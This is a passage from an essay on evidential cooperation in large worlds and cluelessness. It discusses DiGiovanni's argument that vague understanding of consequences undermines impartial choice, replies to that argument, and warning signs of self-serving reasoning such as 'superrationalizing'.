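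1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, a person needs a reason to expect that an ideal version of herself, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If her understanding of the consequences is vague enough, she has no such reason for any ranking of the two, including a tie.
3. Her understanding of the consequences across the whole universe is that vague for every pair of actions.

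On this view, she should use a range of estimates instead of inventing a single one. Suppose the shared project produces 10 units per dollar if it works and loses 10 if it backfires, and she can defend any chance of backfiring between 20 and 60 per cent. Its expected value is then between −2 and 6 units per dollar. The project is worthwhile only if that value is more than 1.98, so some defensible estimates favour it and others don't, and she has no impartial reason to choose either option.

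DiGiovanni rejects the view that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, because not knowing which way the effects point is no reason to treat them as exactly balanced. Discovering a new effect should also change a person's view of those still unknown, which would upset the balance. He mentions possible interactions with other universes as an example of something beyond well-calibrated intuition. This is a serious problem for a proposal about agents beyond causal reach.

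Two replies in a recent essay competition accept part of his case. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear when a person's understanding becomes too vague for her best guess to be trustworthy, and argues that someone could justifiably choose in at least some contrived situations. DiGiovanni places the boundary where a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* agrees that cluelessness is a serious challenge but recommends starting with the reasons for and against particular actions instead of total welfare. That approach may still justify kindness or honesty, but it gives little support to ECL, whose distinctive reason to help strangers is the expected effect on distant places.

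DiGiovanni also considers setting aside the effects we are clueless about and acting on the rest, which he thinks would arguably favour causes with near-term benefits. Someone who helps farm animals could still count the benefits to those animals, but someone practising ECL would probably have to set aside all the benefits she hoped for. DiGiovanni allows that cautious actions, such as saving resources until the situation is clearer, might be justified. If they are, the suffering reducer has a better case for leaving decisions to better-informed successors than for spending more than half her budget on strangers now.

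### Signs that the reasoning has gone wrong

A person who practises ECL should expect to give something up. Suppose the suffering reducer concludes that most aliens care mainly about suffering, that moral reflection will make people care more about it, and that she can cooperate best by continuing her existing work. Each conclusion might be true, and Finnveden gives a reason why concern about suffering could be unusually common. But if every uncertain judgement favours her original plan, she is probably doing what Gloor calls superrationalizing. She can check for this by asking whether an art lover with the same evidence could just as easily conclude that most aliens care about art.

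She may still be right to carry on as before, perhaps because she accepts Buhler's no-big-deal prior or thinks she knows too little to help anyone. If so, she should give that reason rather than describe her usual work as a service to strangers. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about impartial altruists in general. If someone has no idea whether her work is best, and does it only because nobody has suggested anything better, she is more likely to stay open to a better suggestion if she admits this to herself.

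Making exceptions is another warning sign. If she exempts suffering from compromise because she thinks it is too important, she is like Dennis, who wanted to be the one exception in the donation game. She should expect art lovers to exempt art for the same reason.

Surprising conclusions can be as suspect as convenient ones. Oesterheld rejects an argument that ECL might recommend sabotaging peace between nuclear powers. The argument is that people who lived through a nuclear war might become less concerned about violence, and enough distant cooperators might share their values. He thinks it requires more assumptions than other arguments about what to do, and less likely ones. He also expects that a catastrophe would make people more tribal, and few distant cooperators would share their particular loyalties.
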